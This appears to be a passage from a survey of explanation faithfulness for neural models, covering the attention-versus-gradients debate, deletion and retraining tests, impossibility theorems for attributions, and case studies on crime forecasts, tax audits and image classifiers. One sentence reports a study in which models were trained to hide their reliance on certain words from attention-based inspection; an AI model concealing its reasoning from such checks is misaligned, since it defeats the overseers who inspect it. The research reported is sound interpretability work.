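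They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions). For the same review, they found a set that emphasized "was" and left the model's output at 0.01. They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on none of the same words. In many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to 0.69.

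The exception was when the model classed a patient as diabetic from a discharge summary. Shuffling the weights then changed the prediction considerably, and the search found only weights similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such summaries almost determine the diagnosis. The same might be true of an emergency call that depends on one phrase, but they did not test emergency calls.

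Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the experiments with alternative attention weights. One objection is that other weights giving the same prediction are bound to exist. Suppose three positions add 2, 1 and 0 to the logit per unit of weight. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a logit of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 words. For a review of that length, the model combines 179 numbers into one, and a vast number of different weightings give the same total.

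They also object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights independently of the part of the network that computes them. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the text and might never produce the altered ones, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. Their experiment therefore shows how the final layer would respond to other weights, but not that the trained model could have reached its prediction with them.

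Wiegreffe and Pinter's most general objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Attention can provide an explanation without providing the only one. If either "not breathing" or "unresponsive" would have been enough to trigger an alert, an explanation that cites one phrase is not false just because a different explanation could cite the other. Jain and Wallace anticipated this objection and answered that a model should then highlight every sufficient reason. A dispatcher who may have misheard one phrase would want to see both.

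The objection is weaker for the film review, because "waste" is a reason to call a review negative and "was" is not. The altered weights probably gave the same output because the recurrent network had already spread the negative judgement across many positions, including the one for "was". If so, both heat maps mislead in the same way, by attributing each position's weight to the word at that position.

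### Removing positions from trained models

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether positions with large attention weights matter most to the final layers. This was an easier test for attention because it did not check whether a position stands for its word. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers.

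"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested attention by setting chosen weights to zero, rescaling the others to sum to 1 and running the final layers again. Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, as it should if attention measures importance. But the effects were small. In one group of recurrent models, neither removal changed the model's answer in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset.

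Serrano and Smith then removed positions one at a time until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by the product of weight and gradient. Sixteen of their models had a recurrent or convolutional network before the attention layer. In all sixteen, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of them, it needed fewer for more than half of the texts. The product order often did slightly better than the gradient order.

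Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign. A position that counts against the predicted class has a negative gradient, so it comes last in the gradient order. It may still have a large attention weight, in which case it is removed early in the attention order, and removing it only strengthens the model's answer.

When no network mixed the words before the attention layer, attention ranked positions about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the positions before a model's answer changed, whatever order they removed them in. The answers of recurrent networks that applied attention to all the words of a text changed only after many more removals than those of convolutional networks, which mix only neighbouring words. An explanation that needs hundreds of positions would be useless to a triage nurse even if it were faithful.

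### Four tests for a particular model

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that developers can run on their own models, and applied the tests to recurrent classifiers like those of Jain and Wallace.

The simplest test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the model. If the model performs just as well, it does not need attention, and its weights cannot explain much. On two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because the models did not need attention for them.

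Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary when no one deliberately changes them. The weights hardly changed on short sentences from film reviews, but they varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. This makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. However, if a hospital retrained such a model, the attention weights could highlight different words in the same note, even if the predictions stayed the same.

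Another test trains a simpler network, which processes each word by itself, to use the attention weights. If the weights mark informative words, the network should perform better with them.

The last test trains a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions while giving different attention weights. It minimises

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

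where a larger λ pushes the attention weights further apart. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace found separately for each text, the adversary's weights come from a single trained model that has to work on every text. The table gives F1 scores for the tests with equal weights and with the simpler network.

| Task | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, learned weights from the recurrent model | Simple network, adversary's weights |
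|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Chronic or acute anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On full film reviews, one adversarial model reached an F1 of 0.906, as good as the original's, although its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405. On the short sentences, the weights could move almost as far as possible without increasing the difference in predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one faithful account of a model. They add that Jain and Wallace greatly exaggerated how easily the weights can change by altering them separately for each text.

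The simple network's results support the defence of attention. It always did better with the learned weights than with equal ones, and it did better with the learned weights than with the adversary's on every task except anaemia, where the two were almost level. Ordinary training therefore tends to put attention on informative words. However, these results show only that the words are useful for the task, not that the recurrent model relied on them.

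The results on the full film reviews also show that good predictions do not guarantee meaningful weights. The adversary whose weights cut the simple network's score to 0.700 had an F1 of 0.905, so it predicted as well as the original even though its attention gave weight to much less useful words. A service that checks only a model's accuracy would miss this difference.

The significance of the adversarial networks depends on what an explanation should describe. Sarpong and Commey summarise the problem as a model's output not uniquely determining its attention weights. This is a serious fault if an explanation should depend only on the relation between inputs and outputs, as the axiom of implementation invariance requires. But an explanation of a network's internal steps should differ between two networks that work differently. The adversary is a separate network, so its weights do not show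 that the original's weights misdescribe how the original works. Settling that requires changing the original's inputs or internal values and measuring the effect, as Serrano and Smith did.

### Why not use gradients instead?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that most of this dispute is unnecessary. Researchers who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which words mattered most to a prediction, and saliency methods, including gradient times input, integrated gradients and deletion, are designed for that purpose. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients instead of using the gradients directly.

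"The Elephant in the Interpretability Room" favors saliency methods over attention, mainly on the technical ground that they usually cover the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in the middle. The paper dismisses the objection that attention is easier to obtain, noting that computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. It also describes a study in which Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on certain forbidden words while still relying on them. A triage model could similarly lower a patient's urgency because of the word "interpreter" while putting almost no attention on it.

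The case for gradients is weaker when the model's attention is highly concentrated, because softmax saturation can then hide how one word directs attention to another. Bastings and Filippova do not recommend any particular saliency method. They acknowledge that some of these methods are unreliable, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a narrow sense.

They also limit their argument to model developers, who need faithful explanations to find faults. Attention may still be useful for other users and purposes. They cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which people finished a task faster with highlights from a model trained to match human judgements than with highlights from ordinary attention. An operator might benefit from such highlights as a reading aid, provided she does not take them for the model's reasons.

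### Sparse attention

One proposed remedy is to make attention sparse. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, so every word in a long transcript gets some attention. An alternative function, sparsemax, can set small weights to 0. In the earlier call with attention scores of 2.2 for "please" and 0 for "unresponsive", a softmax gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0. A position with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the average, so a short list of highlighted positions accurately shows which ones the layer used.

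A layer with sparse attention can still use information from words that get zero weight, because the few positions that keep their weights can hold information from many words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks and transformers to judge film reviews and sort newsgroup posts. They used gradients to measure how many words influenced each position, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). With sparse attention, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.91, hardly lower than with a softmax.

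On film reviews, the correlation between attention and the importance of the words fell as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparser attention leads the network to spread information across positions. They note that Treviso and Martins, using a different measure, found instead that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions. A sparse heat map is easier to read, but a developer would need to test it on the model in question before presenting it as more faithful.

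### From recurrent networks to transformers

Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all studied classifiers with a single final layer of attention or tested only that layer. Serrano and Smith warn that models with several attention heads, or with attention between all pairs of positions, might behave differently. Current language models have both features in many layers.

The finding that equal weights often do just as well probably does not carry over to transformers. In a transformer, positions can exchange information only through attention, so the model can hardly work without it. Bastings and Filippova report that translation models become much worse with equal weights, and they cite Vashishth and colleagues, who argue that classifying single texts was the wrong test because attention matters less there. But a model can depend on its attention layers even if their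 weights don't measure how important each word is. Ding and colleagues found that even in translation, saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did.

Abnar and Zuidema's results for the later layers of their small transformer suggest that the problem of mixing does carry over to transformers. In the transformers that Meister and colleagues trained, attention was also linked less strongly to words than to positions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes raw attention in vision transformers as only a partial view of how information flows.

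*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, while the words "do not" got 0.6% in both. Someone who inspected these weights could not have told whether the instruction had worked. Dispatchers would face the same difficulty if they used average attention on "not" to check whether a model had understood "not breathing", although generating text is a different task from scoring a call.

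No proof has settled the dispute for either kind of network. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described an early resolution as unlikely, and the mathematical study *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Developers therefore have to test each model individually.

### A crime model put to the tests

Rayhan and Hashem (2020) ran such tests on the public safety model they describe in *AIST*. The network predicts how many crimes of four categories will occur in each of Chicago's 77 community areas over the next four hours. They trained it on the first eight months of 2019, using crime records, taxi trips and the locations of places such as shops and offices. Separate attention layers weight neighbouring areas, these outside features, earlier time steps, and the recent, daily and weekly trends.

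Rayhan and Hashem write that Wiegreffe and Pinter's study "nullifies" the earlier criticism of attention. That overstates it, because Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations and confirmed that adversaries exist. But Rayhan and Hashem did check whether their own weights were faithful, using Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests with equal weights, different random starting values and a trained adversary. They skipped the test with a simpler network because their attention layers do not fit its set-up.

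The table gives the average error in the number of crimes predicted. The adversaries shown are the most accurate among those whose attention differed from the original's by at least about half the possible maximum.

| Crime category | Learned attention | Equal attention | Adversarial attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.8747 | 0.9776 | 1.1807 |
| Criminal damage | 0.3615 | 0.3738 | 0.3734 |
| Battery | 0.6910 | 0.7206 | 0.8029 |
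| Narcotics | 0.3399 | 0.3634 | 0.5537 |

For theft, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones raises the error by 12%, and replacing them with adversarial weights, which are very different, raises it by 35%. The model therefore relies on its learned attention. For criminal damage, each change raises the error by only about 3%. By the logic of the tests, attention passes for theft but fails for criminal damage, although Rayhan and Hashem take the table as support for attention in all four categories. They also found that criminal damage follows no daily or weekly pattern, so attention has little to pick out in that category.

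This contrast rests on average errors, which are limited evidence because two models can have the same error and still make different predictions. The table also does not show how much the errors vary between random starting values. The adversary test compares the predictions directly, and *AIST* plots the results for six combinations of area and crime category. Rayhan and Hashem judge attention faithful in five of them, three for theft and two for battery. In the sixth, which is for theft in another area, the weights could change greatly with little effect on the predictions, so they judge attention not faithful. None of the six concerns criminal damage or narcotics.

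Whether attention passes the test can therefore vary by crime category and by area within the same model. A police planner would need a separate result for each combination she wanted to explain, and there are 308. Rayhan and Hashem consider their six plots representative because they cover every degree of faithfulness, but she cannot tell from them which degree applies to her district.

The heat maps that a planner would see show contributions rather than the tested attention weights themselves. Rayhan and Hashem calculate each contribution by multiplying an attention weight by the input and by learned weights, which takes account of the size of the input. However, the contributions of neighbouring areas and outside features describe the network's internal representation of an area, not the final number of crimes. On the Near North Side, a business district, offices and other professional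 premises contributed most. Rayhan and Hashem find this result sensible, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful.

They never compared the attention weights or the contributions with gradients or with the effect of removing an input, so the agreement that Jain and Wallace required is untested for this model, even for theft. Testing it would not require retraining the model. A developer could differentiate the predicted number of thefts with respect to each input, then replace the count of professional premises with the city average and see whether the prediction changes.

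## How faithfulness is measured and where the measures fail

Most measures of faithfulness change the input and run the model again, as in the check suggested for the Chicago theft forecast. If an explanation correctly ranks the inputs by how much the model relied on them, removing the top-ranked ones should change the output most. But a network usually cannot run with an input missing, so the tester has to replace it, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

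### Removing and restoring inputs

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the predicted class against the share removed. A small area under this curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from an image with little or no information and restores pixels in the same order, and a large area under its curve is good.

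Petsiuk and colleagues wanted their deletion and insertion tests to replace comparisons between explanations and regions that people had drawn, because those comparisons measure plausibility. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends the tests to models that predict a quantity, such as the number of thefts.

Researchers who work on text often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 with a benchmark called ERASER. Let f be the probability of the predicted class and r the set of words that an explanation selects:

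comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model needed the selected words. A sufficiency score close to 0 is good because it means the selected words alone give nearly the same probability as the whole text.

### A deletion test by hand

The capped model from the section on saturation, f = min(1, x1 + x2), shows how these measures can conflict when the caller has said both "not breathing" and "unresponsive".

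| Removed | f | Fall in f |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | – |
| "Not breathing" | 1 | 0 |
| "Unresponsive" | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

Removing one phrase at a time suggests that neither matters, as does gradient times input, but the model's output falls by 1 when both are removed, which suggests that both matter. Integrated gradients is consistent with the second test because it attributes 0.5 to each phrase, which adds up to the fall of 1.

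An explanation that selects only "not breathing" has a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst score in this example, because f stays at 1 when the phrase is removed. Its sufficiency is also 0, but that is the best possible score, because the phrase alone keeps f at 1.

Curves can distinguish explanations that single deletions cannot. For example, the input might also contain the word "please", which the model ignores. If an explanation ranks the two phrases above "please", f takes the values 1, 1, 0 and 0 as they are deleted in ranked order, and the area under the curve is 0.5. If it ranks "please" between the phrases, the values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the area is 0.83. A lower area is better in the deletion test, so the explanation that ranks both phrases first scores better. The insertion test gives both explanations 0.83, because restoring the first phrase already brings f to 1.

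*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes a related difference on images. Deletion gives better scores to maps that sharply mark a few regions, while insertion gives better scores to maps that are more spread out. A developer who reports only one of the two tests may therefore be deciding which explanation method ranks first. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it.

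### Correlation, stability, retraining and random weights

Faithfulness correlation tests the sizes of attributions as well as their order. The tester removes many random sets of features, and for each set S compares two numbers:

the sum of the attributions in S, and f(x) − f(x without S)

The score is the correlation between them across all the sets, where 1 is best and 0 means the attributions predict nothing. Murphy and Shrestha used this kind of test on their vision transformer, and integrated gradients scored close to 0.

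Attributions can correlate perfectly with the falls in f and still have the wrong values. In the call with both phrases, the tester can remove the first phrase, the second, or both. The integrated gradients attributions for these three deletions add up to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, while f falls by 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is exactly 1, although the attributions are wrong for both single deletions. If the tester removed only one phrase at a time, f would never fall and the correlation would be undefined.

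Stability measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A common version takes the largest value, over inputs x* close to x, of

distance between the attributions for x and x* / distance between x and x*

It is good for an explanation to change little when the input changes slightly, but this stability does not establish faithfulness. A method that highlighted the same three words in every emergency call would be perfectly stable, even if the model ignored those words. And if a triage model switches abruptly from one rule to another at a body temperature of 39°C, a faithful explanation should change abruptly there too.

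Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing a model on inputs unlike its training data. The tester removes the top-ranked features from every training and test case, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the explanation found the informative features. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings in Hooker's benchmark.

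Retraining, however, produces a new model that may work differently from the old one. Suppose a dispatch model relies only on "not breathing", but callers who say this nearly always say "unresponsive" too. A faithful explanation would select "not breathing". Once the tester removed that phrase, the new model would learn to use "unresponsive" and remain accurate, so the faithful explanation would get a bad score. If a blank appears wherever "not breathing" stood, the new model can also learn that a blank means cardiac arrest. A later method, ROAD, tries to limit such effects by filling the gaps with more realistic values.

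In the weight randomisation check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, the tester replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it depends little on what the model learned. Some saliency methods failed this check. Passing it is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can change with the weights and still describe the trained model badly.

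### What stands in for a removed input

Petsiuk and colleagues recognised that the values used to replace missing pixels can add evidence of their own. For example, a classifier may label an oval region restored on a plain grey canvas as a balloon. They therefore started the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. Both choices affect the results, and they adopted the blurred canvas partly because it gave every method a higher score.

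Deleting words from text causes similar problems. Removing "not" from "not breathing" reverses the meaning, so the test measures the effect of that reversal as well as the effect of losing a word. For measurements such as blood pressure, choosing a replacement value raises the same problems as choosing a baseline. A large change in the score may reflect an unusual replacement value rather than an important input.

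*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, measured this effect on breast scans. The researchers used 1,022 magnetic resonance images of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained a vision transformer that reads each scan as a series of slices. They then ran deletion tests on 116 scans, using four ways of removing a region. Two methods replaced the region with an extreme dark or bright value, well outside the range of the real scans. The third used the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the transformer from using the region.

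The table gives the average area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout adds gradients to attention rollout, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Explanation | Extreme dark | Darkest in scan | Extreme bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
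| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were replaced with extreme dark values, the best explanation beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The dark patches probably disturbed the model wherever they fell, so the ranking hardly mattered. With attention masking, the best explanations beat random by 0.176. A hospital that ran only the dark-value test might conclude that all these explanations were worthless.

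In the paper's results, the replacement mainly affects how far a good explanation stands out from a random one. The results give weaker support for the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM change places, but their margins of error overlap under every replacement, and both always score better than HiResCAM. The researchers consider attention masking the most principled choice for a transformer. It leaves the rest of the scan intact, although the model may never have seen a scan with regions missing.

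The study also found that the deletion test favours class-specific gradient maps, such as Grad-CAM's, over attention rollout, because it measures the model's confidence in a single class. When the researchers removed this advantage by averaging the absolute maps of the gradient methods over all three classes, Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.413 of plain rollout. Averaging may have damaged Grad-CAM in other ways, so the lost class information may not explain the whole rise. But when the test compares a map for "malignant" with a map for no particular class, the result partly reflects that difference in class information.

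These results come from one model with a test accuracy of 57%. The low accuracy does not invalidate them, because a faithful explanation should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one. However, other models might respond differently to the same replacements.

### Unequal amounts of information

A deletion test is fair only if it removes the same amount of information for every explanation. Some newer tests for language models do not meet this condition, because they keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They set the embeddings of the other words to zero. Keeping words by probability avoids having to choose a cut-off between important and unimportant words.

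Let D_kept be the distance between the model's outputs for the original text and for a text sampled in this way, and D_0 the distance between its outputs for the original text and for a completely blank one. A second sample, with a distance D_removed, reverses the probabilities so that important words are the likeliest to disappear. The scores are

soft sufficiency = max(0, D_0 − D_kept) / D_0

soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D_0

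High values are good for both, unlike in the original definition of sufficiency.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, January 2026) showed that a method can improve its soft sufficiency score simply by assigning larger attribution values. On film reviews classified by Llama 3.1, a decoder-only model, which reads text from left to right, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. The random attributions scored higher because they kept more of the text, not because they identified better words.

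Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, attributions of 0.8 and 0.4 average 0.6, but with α = 2 they become 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.4. This preserves the ranking of the words and makes every method keep the same expected share of them. They repeated the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reported the area under the resulting curve.

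With this control, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. But on comprehensiveness, averaged over five datasets, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Either those methods are hardly faithful, or the corrected test still measures faithfulness poorly. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random attributions only at higher values of π, and they cannot say whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the top-ranked words are in the wrong order.

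The control does not fix two other problems. Embeddings of zeros still do not look like real text, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. The test also treats attributions as probabilities of keeping a word, although integrated gradients was designed to divide a difference in the output. Huang and Chan's own method, which adapts Grad-ECLIP to language models, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but they acknowledge that it suits tests of this kind better than tests that depend on the order of a few top words.

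### Equally faithful, different reasons

Explanations can pass the same test equally well and still give an operator different reasons. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes one stop at a time. Each of the 50 customers has a location, a demand and a time window, and the vehicle has a limited capacity. Afifi used the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to explain the choice of each stop in six versions of the network.

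In one test of faithfulness, the data of the customer with the largest attribution were altered to see whether the network would choose a different stop. With the plain gradient, the network's choice changed in 46% to 52% of steps, depending on the version. Averaged over the six versions, the rates for the three methods were within two percentage points of one another.

He also grouped the attributions into families, such as demand and capacity, geometry, and time windows. For the version built on a standard attention network, the plain gradient assigned about 60% of the attribution to demand and capacity. Integrated gradients assigned the largest share, more than 40%, to time windows. DeepLIFT assigned its largest share to the changing state of the route, such as the remaining capacity. A dispatcher who asked why the van was going to a particular customer could therefore get an explanation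 based on load or on timing, depending on the method.

Afifi's deletion test altered whole customers, so it shows only that the methods were about equally good at picking out the customers who mattered. The explanations disagree about the types of information within customers' records, and the test did not measure how faithfully they represent the influence of demand and time windows. It therefore does not establish his conclusion that equally faithful explanations can differ. One could check this by relaxing all the time windows, then all the demands, and comparing how often the network's choice changed. Part of the disagreement may also come from units, which affect plain gradients.

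Afifi also ran a version of the weight randomisation check. In the attention network, altering the top customer changed the chosen stop in 47% of steps with trained weights and 27% with random ones. In a network designed for graphs, the figures were 49% and 12%. He infers that part of the attention network's attributions reflects its architecture rather than its training. Another explanation is that a randomised network gives the stops nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny disturbance can change which one it selects. Consistent with this, altering the top customer reduced the log-probability of the chosen stop by 6.18 in the trained attention network but by only 0.01 in the randomised one.

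To measure stability, each version was retrained from different random starting values. The top customer was the same in only about half of the comparisons, while the dominant family was the same in 63% to 99%. A dispatcher could therefore rely more on an explanation that named a family, such as "time windows decided this", than on one that named a customer, provided that everyone used the same attribution method.

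### What an attribution provably cannot show

Operators often want to use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods cannot support this use in general.

Suppose a fire danger model uses only temperature, and its logit is 0 at a baseline of 20°C and 1 at today's 35°C. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 for temperature, however the logit behaves between or beyond those points. The attribution is the same whether the logit is still rising at 35°C or peaked at 30°C and is now falling, so a fire manager can't use it to tell whether a hotter afternoon would raise the score.

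The theorem turns this into a test between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rising near this input" and "falling near this input". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of keeping the first when that is true, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

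A coin toss already achieves equality, so the attribution adds nothing that is guaranteed.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, as does the version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. Guided IG integrates along a different path but also meets them, because in such a sum each input contributes the same total along any path.

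Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three uses:

- describing how the output responds to changes in one feature near a given case
- recourse, which means finding whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the outcome
- detecting spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, by checking whether the output responds to them

The proof assumes inputs that can take more than a few values, a baseline outside the range of changes in question, and a class of models flexible enough to change slope between the two. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models do not. The theorem as stated does not cover yes/no inputs such as "not breathing", although the capped example shows that attributions can mislead there too.

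The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes, because the gradient measures exactly how the output responds to them. This guarantee does not hold for larger changes. Attention weights have no similar guarantee, although the theorem does not cover them either, because they are not complete. Integrated gradients still correctly divides the difference in output between a case and its baseline, but it is a mistake to read that division as a prediction of what a change would do.

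A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They proved that for the simple models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time under one set of conditions. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

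This is the theorem from which Sarpong and Commey conclude that methods must sometimes disagree. It does not go that far. It limits what anyone can infer from one class of attributions, and it leaves a direct alternative, which is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, n random changes of size up to δ detect an effect of at least ε with probability

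1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in one feature and an effect of 1%, five runs find the effect with a probability of 0.92. When ten features change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs to raise the probability above 0.9. A few runs can therefore answer a fire manager's question about temperature directly, but a search through combinations of inputs can take thousands.

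Checking an explanation directly requires access to the model, which a city that buys risk scores from a vendor may not have. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor who receives only a set of cases with their scores and explanations. Each explanation is meant to describe the model within a small region around its case. The auditor can test this only if other cases fall in the same region, which becomes less likely as the regions get smaller. The city would do better to ask the vendor to score extra cases close to the ones in dispute. Even an explanation that fits its region can mislead in other ways.

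### A test against tax audits

All these measures lack a known right answer. Researchers working with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found a public-sector case that has one. *Taxes are what we pay for civilized society*, from the research group Stanford RegLab, describes how the IRS has chosen whom to audit since the 1970s, mainly by a form of linear discriminant analysis, which scores a return by a weighted sum. RegLab is helping the agency develop newer methods. A more complex model would give an auditor a risk score for the whole return without showing which lines to examine, and an explanation might identify those lines.

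The researchers used real audits in which examiners had checked the returns of randomly selected taxpayers line by line. Random selection matters because audits chosen on suspicion would show only the kinds of error that the IRS already looks for. For one component of under-reported tax, the audits showed how much of the total came from each line, so the researchers could apply local explanation methods, which explain one prediction at a time, to a model of that total and compare the explanations with the true errors on each line.

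The explanations improved as the underlying model improved, but even for a theoretically perfect model, they failed to recover the true risk of each line. Estimating each line's risk directly could be more accurate, while simple rules of thumb often missed the complexity of the risk.

A faithful explanation of a perfect model can still mislead an auditor. Suppose every taxpayer who claims high vehicle expenses reports them honestly but hides $1,000 of cash income. A perfect model of total under-reporting would predict $1,000 for each of these taxpayers, and a faithful attribution would assign the whole amount to vehicle expenses. The auditor would check those expenses, find nothing wrong and perhaps close the case.

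The explanation in this case would pass a deletion test, because removing the vehicle expenses would remove the predicted $1,000. It correctly identifies the entry the model used, but the auditor needs to know which entry is false. Gradients and any other method that divides a prediction among its inputs have the same limitation. A triage nurse who wants to know whether a high risk score means sepsis or internal bleeding has a similar problem, which a hospital could address by training a separate model for each condition and checking each against confirmed diagnoses.

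## Measured comparisons of the two kinds of explanation

To choose between gradients and attention, a developer would ideally compute both on the same model and score them with the same test. Researchers have done this for photographs, hospital notes and translations. For sepsis and wildfire models, they have presented attention alongside another explanation without scoring both on a common measure. Which kind scores better depends heavily on what the test measures.

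### Image classifiers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs throughout. The classifiers were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and seven vision transformers of various designs. Attention rollout ran only on ViT-B/16, the oldest transformer design, because rollout in its usual form starts from a classification token, which the other six transformers lack.

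The table shows some of the results for ViT-B/16. Instability is how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly. Faithfulness correlation, described in the previous section, uses random sets of pixels, and the faithfulness estimate uses successive groups of pixels. The last column gives the share of photographs in which the map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. A random point would fall inside the box about 60% of the time.

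| Method | Instability (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Peak in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.090 | −0.023 | −0.120 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.186 | −0.006 | 0.089 | 0.73 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 | −0.004 | −0.034 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.110 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| Plain gradient | 2.692 | −0.027 | −0.050 | 0.65 |
| VarGrad | 16.413 | −0.026 | −0.039 | 0.76 |

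Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods, mainly because its maps spread their weight almost evenly over every photograph and so could not change much. They scored 0.126 on a measure of concentration, compared with 0.640 for the plain gradient.

RISE, which averages the model's output over thousands of randomly masked copies of a photograph, was the next most stable. Its maps were even flatter, at 0.023. Although both RISE and rollout were stable, RISE had the highest faithfulness estimate of all the methods on this model and rollout had the lowest.

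The tests were too weak for the negative scores to prove that rollout is unfaithful. Across all methods and classifiers, faithfulness correlation stayed between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test showed no significant difference among the eleven methods that ran on every classifier (p = 0.57). Each random set contained 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the photograph, which was probably too few to change the output much. The faithfulness estimate separated the methods better, but the differences were not significant after Nishankar and colleagues corrected for using five measures (p = 0.055), a result they call inconclusive.

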